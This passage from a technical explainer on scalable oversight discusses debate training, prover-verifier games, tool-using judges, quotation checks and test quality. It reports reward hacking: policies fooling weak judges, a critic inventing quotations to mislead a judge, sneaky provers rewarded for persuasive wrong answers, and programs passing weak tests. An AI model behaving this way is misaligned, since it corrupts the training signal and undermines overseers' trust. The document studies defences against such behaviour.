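Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of verdicts but did not train a policy on them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had earlier found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. The main evidence on reward hacking is Kenton and colleagues' training experiment with Gemini models. In its baseline, described earlier, the policy learned to fool a weaker judge.

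In the debate version, the same policy played both a solver and a critic. The judge, which stayed fixed, voted eight times on each solution. If $r$ is the share of votes that accepted the solution, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{solver}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

apart from penalties for format and length. With six votes for acceptance, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's reward did not depend on whether the solution was correct, so it could gain by discrediting a sound one. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they keep only the solver's first answer when the policy goes into use. In Kenton and colleagues' plain-language account of the study, the critic resembles a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt.

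Debate raised the policy's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on true correctness. The improvement is 45% of the possible gain:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point difference is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they were calculated as if several answers to the same question were independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak while the baseline's fell. Developers without gold labels can't tell when a policy has peaked, so they need training that doesn't deteriorate afterwards. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with correctness for much longer.

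Late in training, the solver no longer wrote comments that imitated the judge, which it had done in the baseline, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The experiment shows that a critic can suppress some learned tricks without a person identifying them first. Like the baseline, the experiment meets every condition except the second.

### Limits on the critic

This success depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer, it won nearly every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues that also found higher solver accuracy along with a critic that misled the judge.

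One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but it learned to criticize correct solutions anyway because that earned more reward. Many of its objections were still useful because they pointed out steps the solver had skipped.

With a weakened judge that had little room to reason, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge. Replies made no difference to the ordinary judge, so they seem most valuable when the judge can't do much checking itself.

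Debate also makes training slower and more complicated. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write better solutions. They have not shown that the benefit extends to essays or advice, where the judge cannot derive a definite answer to compare with the policy's.

### Training the verifier on its own mistakes

A critic helps the judge with one solution at a time, while the judge's weaknesses stay where they are. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead retrained the judge as the policy improved. Their method repeats four steps:

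1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. Retrain the verifier to judge the provers' new solutions, then return to the second step.

In simplified form, if $v$ is the verifier's score and $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the provers' rewards are

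$$R_{\text{helpful}} = c\,v, \qquad R_{\text{sneaky}} = (1 - c)\,v$$

The sneaky prover supplies the errors that ordinary test sets lack. The judge in an earlier example accepted 10% of plain wrong answers and 60% of persuasive ones, for a false positive rate of 50% once 80% were persuasive. Suppose that retraining on sneaky solutions cut the 60% to 15%. The same shift in the policy would then leave the false positive rate at

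$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 14\%$$

As training went on, the verifier became more robust to attack and the helpful prover became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people with limited time to check the solutions. During training, these people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

The sneaky prover trained only against a small model, yet its solutions also became harder for people to judge, so small models and hurried people evidently share some weaknesses. Unlike the people, the verifier could learn from each round of attacks, so it grew more robust while their accuracy declined.

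This is intended sophistry, because the researchers rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong. RLHF may lead to different errors. A verifier trained this way is best prepared for the tricks its own sneaky prover found, and a policy with other abilities could find new ones.

### The need for correct labels

Adversarial training also requires knowing which solutions are wrong, both to reward the sneaky prover and to correct the verifier. Math problems with known answers meet this requirement. For a reward model trained on human preferences, people would have to label the new attacks, and the attacks that matter most are the ones people would mislabel. Retraining on those labels would teach the reward model to accept those attacks.

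Better labels can come from people with more time or from the reference sources, but every round needs more of them.

In a separate experiment with fixed solutions, Kenton and colleagues compared two ways of using gold labels to train a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing a fixed judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest the judge may have been too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. Developers with enough labels to train a critic may get more from using it as the judge than from having it advise a weaker judge.

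### Judges that use tools

Tools give the judge evidence that doesn't come from another model's argument. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified the tools that 34 such judges used and found that running code and searching for information were the most common.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that writes a step of reasoning, writes and runs a short Python program, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it reaches a verdict. In the tournament debate, such a judge could have run the disputed program and seen that it printed 3.

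A judge with access to a tool may not use it well. In the REFUTE benchmark, running code helped DeepSeek-R1 but not o3-mini. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, judges of software have so far made only limited use of existing programming tools.

Tools work best when they measure exactly what the judge has to check. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) gave LLM judges the tools for checking whether proposed antibodies met each of several requirements. In 1,900 checks, Claude Opus 5 agreed with the programmed verdict every time. However, the tools could measure every requirement, so a short program could have replaced the judge. The result shows that the judge used and reported the measurements correctly, but it is little evidence that a judge can detect flaws that no tool measures.

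Search tools help check claims about the world, such as a product's features in the shopping experiments. Checking each claim takes time and money. A search may also turn up an unreliable page or nothing at all, and finding nothing doesn't prove that a claim is false.

### A quotation that isn't in the source

Checking quotations is the simplest outside check. Suppose a policy has to use a long report to explain why work on a bridge stopped. The report contains the sentence "The council had not run out of money when work stopped in March," and elsewhere gives the reason, which is that the steel was late. The policy answers that the council ran out of money, and offers a quotation as evidence.

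A judge without the report can only ask whether the quotation is relevant and supports the answer. A text search takes the words between the quotation marks, ignores capitals and punctuation, and looks for the same sequence in the report. Here are three quotations that the policy might use:

| Quotation | Judge without the report | Exact search | Search that allows 10% of words to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
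| "Funds were exhausted by early spring" | Could accept | No match | No match |
| "The council had run out of money when work stopped in March" | Could accept | No match | Match |
| "run out of money when work stopped in March" | Could accept | Match | Match |

The first quotation is fabricated, and both searches flag it. The second omits the word "not" from a thirteen-word passage. An exact search flags this quotation, but a more tolerant one accepts it. Developers might want the more tolerant search because an exact search also flags honest quotations with a small copying error.

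The third quotation is genuine but cut to reverse its meaning, so searching for the words alone won't catch it. Showing the judge the whole sentence around each match would expose this with little extra work. But the judge would have to read the rest of the source to catch a complete sentence that the report contradicts ten pages later, which is closer to what the reading policy did in the human study.

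A judge that has the source may still fail to check quotations against it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic persuaded the weakened judge with invented quotations from the solution, even though the judge had access to the solution. A few lines of code could have compared the quotations with the solution in a fraction of a second, without a model, before the judge saw either.

### Tests and proofs

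Running tests is a strong check on a program only if the tests are sound. Elasky and colleagues used language models to help review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks, and the models flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One test gave a program three files whose simplified names were all "txt" and required three saved files with that name, which is impossible in a single folder.

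Faulty tests can also make a good judge appear bad. In the researchers' earlier experiments with these tasks, judges had a measured false positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute the difference to defects in the tasks, whose tests sometimes failed programs that followed the instructions.

The opposite defect, tests that are too weak, is more dangerous for training. The review found 243 cases in which a trivial program could pass. A policy trained on those tests could learn to write such programs, as the programming policy in the human study did. Stronger tests can catch these programs, but they take effort to write and cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

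Formal verification can prove that a program meets its requirements on every input. A programmer states the requirements in a precise logical language, and software checks each step of the proof, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* suggests adding formal verification to judges' tools.

The weak point of formal proof is the specification, which may leave out something the program needs to do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Many questions, including most requests for advice, have no formal specification. Where one exists, an expert can check it once and then apply it to every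 program the policy writes for that task.
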